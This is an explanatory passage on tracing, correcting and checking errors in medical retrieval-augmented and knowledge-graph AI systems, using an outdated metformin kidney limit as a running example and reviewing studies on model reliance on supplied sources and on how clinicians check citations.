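A complete trace also doesn't mean that the answer is correct, or correct for the right reason. In one case, the system was asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. It correctly answered India, and the trace led to the word "Indian" at the recorded position, but there the word described the film, not its director. The program had checked that the word was present but hadn't checked what it referred to. A medical system could make the same mistake with a sentence that gives kidney-function limits for two drugs, and assign one drug's limit to the other.

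Another question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The answer, 1986, was correct, and the text supported both triples in the derivation. But the query never checked that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game, so the derivation accurately explained an incomplete query. Scoring only the answers would have counted both cases as successes.

In a third case, the test's creators had listed two passages as necessary to answer a question about the Caledon River, but the derivation used only one, which contained both facts. A checker that required both passages would have marked this valid derivation as incomplete.

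The fourth question was when Aldobrandino's father was born. The graph contained the father under one identifier and his date of birth under another, so the query couldn't connect them and the database returned nothing.

### Why a missing fact is harder to trace than a wrong one

When a wrong fact leads to an answer, a reader can find that fact in the derivation. An empty result has no derivation to check, so El Amrani and Galárraga discovered the duplicate identifier only by examining the graph and the query directly.

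Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with an eGFR of 25 can take metformin, and the database returns no contraindication. The current label may be missing from the collection, or the model may have skipped the sentence with the limit when extracting facts. The rule may also be in the graph under "Glucophage" while the query uses "metformin", or the query may have asked about creatinine instead of eGFR. The result would also be empty if the drug were safe. If the system treats the empty result as "no contraindication", it will approve a drug that this patient must not take.

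A developer can narrow down the cause by removing conditions from the query one at a time. In the Aldobrandino case, searching for the father's name alone would probably bring up both identifiers. If nothing appears even then, the developer has to go back to the source to find out what is missing.

A missing fact can also produce a wrong answer with a normal-looking derivation. If nobody has recorded that a newer rule replaced the 2008 metformin limit, even a query that skips superseded rules will return "contraindicated". The records in the derivation are accurate copies of their sources, and nothing shows that one is missing.

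Tests often fail to reveal gaps in a knowledge graph because researchers write the questions from the graph itself. Hu and colleagues did this for 301 questions, so the graph contained every fact they needed. The full system still left out the required fact in 16 answers, and in 15 of these the fact was not among the 15 triples given to the model. The researchers expect gaps to matter more in ordinary use, since no search can find a fact that isn't stored. Finding gaps requires questions written from an outside source, such as the guideline itself or a list of recent drug approvals.

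The same approach can reveal how old a graph's data is. A graph built from 2021 downloads can't include a drug approval from 2026, and a question about a rule that has changed since 2021 will return the old version. Release dates are a less reliable guide to the age of the data. OptimusKG, which its developers described in April 2026, includes a November 2023 release of Drug Central. *The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)* describes a graph that its developers rebuild every week from 41 databases, but each rebuild copies any outdated information in those databases.

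The age of many knowledge graphs is hard to check. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (Cortes, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 biomedical graphs and found that only nine had clearly identified stable versions. Only three met all five criteria for updates and versions, even though partial compliance counted as a pass.

### When graph facts repeat the retrieved text

Developers often add graph facts to a prompt that already contains passages, expecting the structure to help the model. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues tested this in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (July 2026) by using one graph in two ways. A text search first retrieved three passages for each question. In one version, the system then added at most eight triples from the graph to the prompt. In the other, it added no triples but used the graph's links to find at most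 two more passages.

The clearest results come from questions about Wikipedia articles. "Bridge" questions need a second article that the question doesn't name, while "comparison" questions name both things they compare. The figures are averages over four models, with 50 questions of each kind, and a language model judged the answers.

| Questions | System | All needed articles found | Correct answers | Answers backed by the evidence |
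|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Text search only | 22% | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Bridge | With graph facts | 22% | 50.5% | 37.5% |
| Bridge | With linked passages | 46% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| Comparison | Text search only | 86% | 92.0% | 83.5% |
| Comparison | With graph facts | 86% | 91.0% | 72.0% |
| Comparison | With linked passages | 98% | 93.0% | 86.0% |

The graph facts made little difference to accuracy because they mostly restated the passages. This was partly by design, since the system accepted only triples from articles the search had already found. The result therefore doesn't contradict Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose graph supplied invented facts that the models couldn't have learned elsewhere. It is less clear why fewer answers were backed by the evidence when the prompt included graph facts.

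The linked passages helped with bridge questions because they supplied missing evidence. They barely changed accuracy on comparison questions, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Different names for the same entity limited the benefit, as they did in the Aldobrandino case. None of the questions were about patient care, and the models were small or inexpensive, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine.

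Repeated facts also make an answer harder to trace. If a triple was extracted from the old metformin label, removing that label still leaves the same limit in the prompt, just as the second old label did in the earlier removal test.

### Checking facts one by one

Defenders of structured knowledge can reply that people can at least inspect these errors individually, which isn't possible with a model's weights. The *Meesaya Murukku* case supports them, because a reader who selects that triple can see the misread word at once. A reader also has to check only the few records in the derivation rather than the whole graph.

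This works only if the record leads back to the text. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), two clinicians used general clinical knowledge to rate 50 relationships inferred by a language model, and the average was 4.84 out of 5. By that standard, "metformin is contraindicated in kidney disease" might well pass as somewhat correct, because nothing in the triple indicates that a number is missing. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the graph contained the correct advice that patients with high uric acid should use diuretics with caution, but only the passage included the fact that the drugs are contraindicated for patients with gout.

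Checking a whole graph in advance is rarely practical. At one minute per relationship, checking PrimeKG would take one person about 34 years of full-time work. Checking only its 30,675 contraindications would take about three months, which a hospital might consider worthwhile for the facts most likely to cause harm. But PrimeKG doesn't link them to their drug labels, so the reviewers would first have to find each source.

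A reviewer can find missing records only by going through the source and confirming that each rule in it has a record. Hu and colleagues divided the 2024 diabetes guideline into 370 passages. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 31 hours, which is manageable for one guideline but not for the millions of abstracts in PubMed.

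## Correcting an error at its source

An editor who has traced the metformin error to two old labels still has to make sure every later answer reflects the correction. In a text collection, that means changing the passages and everything the system has computed from them.

### Replacing the text

The work has five steps:

1. Find every passage that states the old limit. A keyword search for "creatinine" and "1.5" catches copies with the same wording, and an encoder search may catch paraphrases. Someone has to read the results, because a passage may mention the old limit only to explain that it no longer applies.
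2. Remove those passages, and add the current label if the collection lacks it.
3. Encode the new passages and update the index. Editing the document alone changes nothing, since the search still uses the vectors of the old text.
4. Clear stored answers. Some systems keep their answers to common questions to save computing time, and a stored answer survives any change to the collection.
5. Ask the original question again, in several wordings and about several patients.

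Lewis and colleagues gave early evidence that new text can change answers without retraining. In the test on political offices described earlier, they ran the same model with each copy of Wikipedia in turn.

| Copy of Wikipedia | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model's weights stayed the same, so the new copy alone raised accuracy on the 2018 leaders from 4% to 68%. But the model still named the former leader for about 10 of the 82 offices. Those answers may have come from its weights, or from articles in the new copy that mention earlier officeholders. The researchers replaced the entire collection, which is easier than finding a few wrong passages among millions.

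### Copies in other documents

A textbook or hospital handout may still give the old metformin limit without mentioning the label it came from. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured this kind of spread for clinical trials that journals had retracted (formally withdrawn). They found 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included them in their calculations.

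The researchers then repeated 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, leaving out the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Retracted trials had seriously distorted the conclusions of 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews.

If an editor deleted a retracted trial from a RAG collection, the reviews and guidelines that relied on it would remain, and the passage retrieved from one of them might not name the trial. The editor would have to find these documents by following citations, and these retracted trials had 82,398. A review's text also doesn't show what its result would have been without the trial. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained volunteers to extract the numbers for recalculating the results.

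### When the model's memory contradicts the new source

A correction can also fail if the model keeps to what it learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, giving each model a document with either the correct answer or an altered one. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, when the correct dose was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the document gave 30 mg and to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg, but it answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

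When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models followed the document 79% to 90% of the time and kept their own answer 4% to 7% of the time. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, they adopted the document's answer 31% to 63% of the time. The abstract gives this figure as over 60%, but that is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. So even in 2024, models rejected a correction much less often than they accepted an error.

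Newer models follow documents even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 general-knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first answered from memory, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models followed the false sentence less often on well-known subjects. A doctor who asks about metformin before supplying the new label may therefore have more trouble correcting the answer than one who supplies the label in a new conversation.

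Medical rules may be harder to correct than film credits because the rules change. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text has the least effect on models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a database entry, but those questions were mostly about facts that don't change.

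In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revised guideline recommendations and gave 14 models the old version of each with the evidence from the updated guideline. They used a language model to judge whether each response identified the change, was clinically correct and included every relevant part of the revision.

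| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the strongest) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Common errors included leaving out an important condition, misstating the strength of the advice and applying it to the wrong group of patients. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses kept outdated content. The rate was 10.6% for revisions that widened eligibility, as the metformin change did, and 3.0% for entirely new recommendations. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the overall rate to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share of full revisions. Since the old recommendation was in the prompt, the outdated content could have come from there or from the model's memory. An editor can rule out the prompt as a source by keeping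 superseded text out of it.

Recommendations that a guideline drops need particular care. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The 2025 guideline of the European Association of Urology no longer recommends it, because the drug lost its FDA approval for urothelial cancer. If an editor only replaces the old guideline with the new one, the collection may contain nothing about the drug, and the model may still recommend it based on its training data. Adding a passage stating that the recommendation no longer applies would be safer.

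### When the model follows a harmful source

Corrections work because models readily follow the documents they are given, but this also lets dangerous errors through. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, along with the trials that answer them. In both the questions and the trials, they replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as heroin.

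Nine models mostly drew the same conclusions from the altered trials as from the real ones. Without the trials, they more often answered that the effect was uncertain. With the altered trials, up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances gave no indication that anything was wrong. Sometimes a model explained the oddity away, for example by suggesting that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

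Instructions to be skeptical helped only a little. Even with them, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average when the treatment was false. The researchers also had another model flag implausible evidence and passed its warnings to two small models, which still tended to accept the evidence.

The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so an answer that only reported their findings was arguably correct. A doctor would still want to know that the studies recommended poison. None of the nine models was among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may flag such problems more often. But an old metformin label is much more plausible than a trial of bowling balls, and Wu and colleagues found that models accept small errors more readily than absurd ones. Someone therefore needs to check each source before it enters the collection, because the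 model is unlikely to catch the error.

### Correcting a record and the answers that depend on it

In a structured store, an editor can change or withdraw one fact and then use the stored derivations to find every answer that depended on it. In the hospital database described earlier, t1 and t4 are the two copies of the old rule. Suppose the database has stored answers for two 60-year-old men:

| Patient and stored answer | Derivation | After withdrawing t1 and t4 |
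|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.6, eGFR 49: contraindicated | (t1 + t4)·t2·t3 | 0, so the answer no longer holds |
| Creatinine 2.8, eGFR 25: contraindicated | (t1 + t4)·t6·t7 + t8·t9 | t8·t9, so the answer still holds |

Here t6 and t7 are the second man's sex and creatinine, t8 is the current rule, and t9 is his eGFR. He still can't take metformin, but now only because of the current rule. In a text system, the editor could see from the log that both answers came from prompts with the old labels, but would have to rerun the model for each patient to learn which answer would change.

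The same method would have spared Xu and colleagues much of their work. If every meta-analysis were stored as a calculation over trial records, software could identify the results that depend on a withdrawn trial and recompute them.

Adding a fact is harder than withdrawing one. When the FDA adds a contraindication, stored answers that were based on finding none may become wrong. Their derivations can't include the new rule because it didn't exist at the time, so the system has to run those queries again.

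Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, give an example of correction in a knowledge graph. In their system, a language model follows links from the subject of the question, keeps the most promising paths and answers when it judges that it has enough facts. Asked for the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, it answered "Bright House Field", which was wrong. The path led to this triple:

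Philadelphia Phillies → arena stadium → Bright House Field

The triple was outdated because the stadium had changed its name. A user who sees the path can have the triple corrected and ask the question again.

This is one illustration, and the paper doesn't measure how often such a trace finds the error or how often correcting it fixes the answer. The user can also ask a language model to make the correction. If the model supplies the new name from memory, someone has to find a source for it, or the graph will contain another fact that nobody can trace.

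### The metformin correction, both ways

| Step | Text collection | Structured store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for passages with the old limit and read them | Read the derivation, which lists t1 and t4 |
| 2 | Remove them and add the current label if it is missing | Find the other records from the same two labels, such as the limit of 1.4 for women |
| 3 | Encode the new passages and update the index | Mark all these records as superseded in April 2016 and cite the FDA's notice |
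| 4 | Clear the stored answers about metformin | List the stored answers whose derivations include any of these records |
| 5 | Ask again in several wordings | Recompute those answers |

Both corrections take five steps, but the editor of the database can tell when each step is complete. The derivation lists every record used to produce the wrong answer, and a query finds every stored answer that used those records. The editor of the text can't be sure that the search found every paraphrase, or that the wording of the next doctor's question won't bring back the error.

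The second step in the database is easy to forget because the man's derivation contains only the limit for men. An editor who withdrew only the records in that derivation would leave the equally outdated limit for women in place.

Once the old rules are gone, the query for contraindications returns nothing for this patient, but it could also return nothing because a rule is missing. A safer query would return the patient's eGFR of 49, the limit of 30 it was compared against, and the requirement for a yearly eGFR test. If a language model writes the answer, the editor also has to test the answer's wording, as a sixth step.

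### Dates, versions and superseded guidelines

Marking a record as superseded is usually better than deleting it. The record can store the dates the rule took effect and stopped applying, along with a link to its replacement. Ordinary queries then use only current rules, while someone reviewing a decision from 2015 can retrieve the rules in force at the time and find that the doctor was right to withhold metformin.

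Passages can have the same dates, and software can exclude expired passages before the search. But a person has to enter the date the rule itself expired, because the document's own date isn't enough, as the reprinted generic label shows.

Models can sometimes work out the order of versions themselves. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* describes a system built with Google's NotebookLM that held several yearly editions of a guideline on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The system correctly reported that the 2023 edition had replaced the older "ABCD" groups with "ABE", and used the new groups to classify a patient. Its answer cited the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions for this classification. The example shows that the system used the new groups instead of the old ones, but not that it would follow the 2025 edition if the three disagreed.

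A collection can also become outdated after someone downloads it. The system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) used UK guidelines obtained on July 16, 2025, and would need a new download to include any later change. Even the latest official version may be out of date. *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation* reviewed 958 recommendations from Colombia's health ministry and the World Health Organization and classified 425 of them (44.4%) as outdated. Readers can't learn that a recommendation is outdated from a link between versions if nobody has written a replacement.

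### Retracted papers

Retractions should be among the easiest errors to catch, because public databases list them. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine free AI tools caught them. Between June and September 2025, they tested the tools on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

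| Tool | All five answers correct | Paper appeared in an overview or article list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Consensus (for research) | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace (for research) | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

OpenEvidence, the tool for clinicians, did well on topic overviews but answered all five questions correctly for only 2 of 13 papers. The scoring was strict, since describing a paper as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong, but a tool could do well in the last column by not finding the paper. A similar doubt applies to *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which asked three models one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper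 behind a question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers without recognizing them as retracted.

These tools have since changed, but the problem hasn't disappeared. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a molecule that regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

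A model's memory is a poor safeguard against using retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 prominent retracted articles. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the answers said that the article had not been retracted.

Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that software check each citation against the retraction notices in Crossref or PubMed. The check needs only the paper's identifier, so it works equally well for text and for records. It can't help before the notice exists, and in Xu and colleagues' study, half of the retracted trials had been in print for more than 21 months before they were retracted. A hospital that saves source identifiers with every answer could at least search for the paper's identifier and find the answers it gave during that time. For a text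 system, the results would include every answer whose prompt contained the paper, whether or not the model had used it.

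## What clinicians and patients can check in practice

An editor who corrects the metformin error can search logs, rerun prompts and compare labels, but the doctor who asked the question usually has only the answer and a few links to work with while the patient is in the room. The record of sources helps that patient only if the doctor opens the right link and notices the problem before making a decision.

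### How often people open the sources

Members of the public rarely open the sources cited in AI-written answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked how a panel of Google users used AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. Only 1% of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. The searches covered all topics, so people who are worried about their health may click more often.

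People don't necessarily check references much more when they are asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. Students checked references most often with ChatGPT, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction with most systems was still above 4 out of 5. The questions were about general knowledge, and 12 students are too few to compare the systems reliably.

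Doctors seem to check more, but the evidence is limited. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians summarized complex cases using a tool that linked its overviews to the clinical notes. They opened an average of 2.9 links per chart review (252 links in 87 reviews). The average was 5.8 for one case and 0.9 for another, so the amount of checking may depend heavily on the patient.

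Borgonovo, Ebbert and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models by Department of Medicine Clinicians*, surveyed clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Of the 217 who answered the question, 120 (55%) said they always or often verify a language model's output. Only 11.6% of the invited clinicians completed the survey, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check.

Usage logs could better show how often users open the sources behind an answer. Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system, answers questions about a patient's record and attaches citations to each claim. Selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" with the original note or data point. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Their main results cover cost, speed and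 types of task, but not how often users opened the cards. No published study appears to have measured this for a medical RAG tool in routine care.

### How long a check takes

Checking can be quick when the source is one patient's record and the link leads to the exact words. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff complete tasks with Scout and with the ordinary record system, and asked them to verify their work when they used Scout. The average time per task fell from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes with Scout, and senior physicians who didn't know which method had produced the results found them about equally accurate. The trial didn't time the checking separately, so it shows only that checking didn't cancel out the time saved. Duke was testing a tool it had developed, but random assignment and blinded scoring reduce the risk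 of bias.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a similar result from a pilot with heart failure patients. Physicians who relied on summaries with links to the source notes often finished their chart reviews faster without losing accuracy.

A link from a summary to its source can lead to the wrong evidence. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes software that lets clinicians click any sentence in a summary to see a matching sentence in the original note. In 46 test sessions, the average usability score was 86 out of 100, but the study didn't measure checking time or whether clinicians caught errors. The software chose each source sentence by comparing vectors and categorized a match as verified if the cosine similarity was at least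 0.70. Because encoders handle negation poorly, "no history of kidney disease" in the note might be treated as verifying "history of kidney disease" in the summary. Clinicians would probably notice this error if they clicked through to the note, but not if they relied on the category.

Checking answers against the medical literature takes longer. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the AI answers took 10 to 60 minutes per review. Most of the models gave no citations, so the checkers had less help than users of a current RAG tool would have.

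Long reference lists make an answer slower to check. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, collected 150 AI answers to doctors' questions about real patients. The answers cited 1,344 papers, or about nine each. At two minutes per paper, a doctor would need 18 minutes to check one answer. If one of the nine citations were bad, a doctor who opened one paper at random would have an 11% chance of finding it, and one who opened three would have a 33% chance.

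Even then, the doctor has to read enough of the source to see that it is bad. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was told to cite PubMed identifiers for every clinical claim, it produced 577 different identifiers, of which 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. A doctor who checked only that one of these papers existed would have found it and might have trusted the answer more.

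### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

The best evidence on how doctors use citations comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a RAG system for skin diseases, and recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. Physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

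CORA helped overall. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers changing from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The effect depended strongly on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
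| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support it.

Trusting an answer with apparent support was still reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. In the first column of the table, physicians corrected 93 of their own errors and gave up 15 correct answers, but they couldn't tell these cases apart when they decided.

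The figures also don't prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and no group saw CORA's answer without citations. Physicians who were already convinced by the answer may have been more willing to rate a passage as supportive. The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% interval runs from 17% to 53%.

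A stale source such as the old metformin label can fully support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong. Better judgment about whether a citation supports an answer would help only with passages that discuss the right disease without supporting the answer.

The physicians in the study also had more help than they would usually have. The software displayed the passages next to the answer and highlighted the relevant sentences. It also required a rating for each passage, whereas doctors in a clinic don't have to read the sources. The estimated time for all 16 questions was 20 to 30 minutes, less than two minutes each.

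*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested members of the public and found that they trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones. But participants who checked the random citations gave those answers an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. These participants may have been more suspicious from the start, so checking isn't necessarily what lowered their trust.

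Readers may miss a bad reference even when they pay extra attention. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who received references spent more time on their first task and clicked more, but the researchers found no evidence that invalid links in that task lowered their trust. Among the five physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, satisfaction with an answer didn't depend on whether its citations were accurate or relevant.

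Showing a calculation may work better than showing a source. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), readers could point to a number in an answer about website visits and see the steps that produced it, such as which visitors the system had counted. In two experiments with 90 people each, seeing these steps made correct figures seem more accurate, and wrong figures less accurate, than they did without an explanation. Showing program code was less effective at exposing the wrong figures.

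A database could show a doctor the metformin rule, the patient's creatinine and the comparison between them in the same way. The experiments weren't about medicine, and the researchers had planted the errors in the wrong figures. An outdated rule is harder to notice, because every step that uses it can be correct.

### Accurate answers that still mislead

An answer can also mislead patients even when every sentence in it matches its source. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, using 178 health searches on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Physicians helped design the searches to resemble ones patients might make in good faith.

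To test searches with a false or doubtful premise, the researchers chose 13 diagnoses that the medical literature treats as controversial. When they searched for a diagnosis by name, both systems always mentioned the dispute. When they searched for its symptoms, which assumes the condition exists, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. A list of symptoms can be faithful to its source and still leave a patient believing in a doubtful diagnosis.

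The wording of a question also changed which sources the patient would see. The researchers asked why each of 28 procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. They compared the two sets of cited pages with the Jaccard similarity:

J = pages cited in both answers ÷ pages cited in either answer

The average overlap in cited pages was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, a score of 0.16 would mean that the two answers shared only about three. When both answers cited the same page, they drew on very different parts of it. A patient who already feared an operation would therefore read mostly about its dangers, with a real source for each one.

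An answer can also leave out context from its source. When asked about double mastectomy for cancer, one system wrote that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. It omitted the cited page's explanation that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. Only 4% of Google searches and 5% of Perplexity searches about a procedure's complications returned figures on how common those complications were.

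A patient who asks why metformin is dangerous for the kidneys might receive a correct, well-cited description of lactic acidosis. If the answer doesn't mention how rare this condition is, the patient might stop taking a useful drug.

Wong and colleagues chose searches that were likely to expose these problems, so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary searches mislead people. A language model did most of the scoring, and the researchers analyzed the answers but didn't test how patients understood them. Both search systems have changed since the study.

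Some answers cite no sources for patients to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. Of these Overviews, 327 (9%) had no citations, and the rest cited 8.5 sources on average. The questions that produced no citations were longer on average, so patients who describe their situation in detail may be more likely to get an answer they can't check. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that patients may also lack the time, language skills, medical knowledge or database access to check answers.

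### Why a citation check can't find an omission

A citation check covers only the claims in an answer, so if the answer leaves out a warning, there is nothing to check. Two measures show the difference:

support = claims that their sources back ÷ claims in the answer

completeness = essential facts in the answer ÷ all essential facts

The correct metformin answer has three essential facts: that the man's kidney function doesn't rule out the drug, and the two conditions about eGFR tests and contrast dye. If the system gives only the first fact and cites the current label, its answer scores 1 out of 1 for support and 1 out of 3 for completeness. Leaving out the two conditions doesn't lower the support score.

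To measure how complete an answer is, someone needs a list of essential facts that doesn't come from the answer itself. The experts in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* worked from such a list, but a doctor with a new question doesn't have one.

When the complete source is known, software can also work in the opposite direction, going through the patient's record and flagging important sentences that the summary left out. *CARE* (2026) describes a small test of this with three clinicians, all of them co-authors. Without the flags, they found 50.4% of the important omissions. With the flags, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, but the clinicians' own share rose only to 60.3%, which wasn't a statistically significant change. Only 17.7% of the flags marked true omissions. The method suits a summary of one patient's record, but not an answer to a general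 question about a drug such as metformin, because no program can compare the answer with everything written about the drug.

A search for contradicting evidence can find some of what an answer leaves out. Sahoo and colleagues entered the BioGen track of TREC 2025, part of a yearly series of search competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In one task, each system receives an answer and must find PubMed articles that support or contradict each sentence. For the claim that a man with a creatinine of 1.6 can't take metformin, a good system would return articles about the 2016 rule change, even though the answer cited only the old label.

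Systems doing this task have to show that sources disagree but don't have to decide which one is right, so a reader would still have to see that the newer rule replaced the older one. A search for contradicting articles would also miss many omissions, because an incomplete answer can still be true. For example, metformin can contribute to lactic acidosis, so the search wouldn't reveal that an answer saying so had left out how rare this is.

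### How rarely studies test medical RAG in use

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues (August 2026), reviews how researchers evaluate these systems. They found 157 studies of RAG in health care, 27 of them on systems that use a graph.

| What the researchers evaluated | Studies |
|---|---|
| The system in or near clinical workflow | 17 of 157 (11%) |
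| The search, separately from the answer | 47 of 157 (30%) |
| Grounding or faithfulness, meaning how well answers follow the retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| The evidence for individual parts of an answer | 22 of 157 (14%) |
| Safety, by a formal method | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| How the graph was built | 6 of 27 graph studies (22%) |

The review counts what researchers tested and doesn't measure how well the systems performed. It also found that studies define their terms inconsistently, so some of the 41 studies may have tested only citation support and not citation faithfulness.

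In 21 of the 27 graph studies, the researchers didn't report evaluating how the graph was built, so a reader couldn't tell from the study how many facts had lost a dose or a condition when they were added to the graph.

### Mayo Clinic's links to the patient record

The Mayo Clinic offers a prominent example of tracing in daily work. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes how the clinic checks AI summaries of patient records:

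1. A language model extracts information from the record and writes a summary.
2. The system splits the summary into individual facts.
3. Software matches each fact to the original documents, with help from CURE, an algorithm that groups similar data and detects outliers.
4. A second language model scores how well each fact agrees with its source.

A doctor can trace each data point to a laboratory result or imaging report. Mayo began with discharge summaries, where early versions made mistakes such as getting a patient's age wrong. It later used the method to summarize records from other hospitals.

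The article reports that the method eliminated nearly all retrieval-related hallucinations in uses other than diagnosis, and that the AI takes about 10 minutes to review outside records, which could take a clinician 90. Both claims come from Matthew Callstrom, a Mayo executive and radiologist. The article cites no study and gives no error rate, number of records or comparison group. The method is plausible, but his statements don't show how well it works. Because the system adds the links after writing the summary, they can show that a source supports a statement (citation support) but not that the system based the statement on that source (citation faithfulness).

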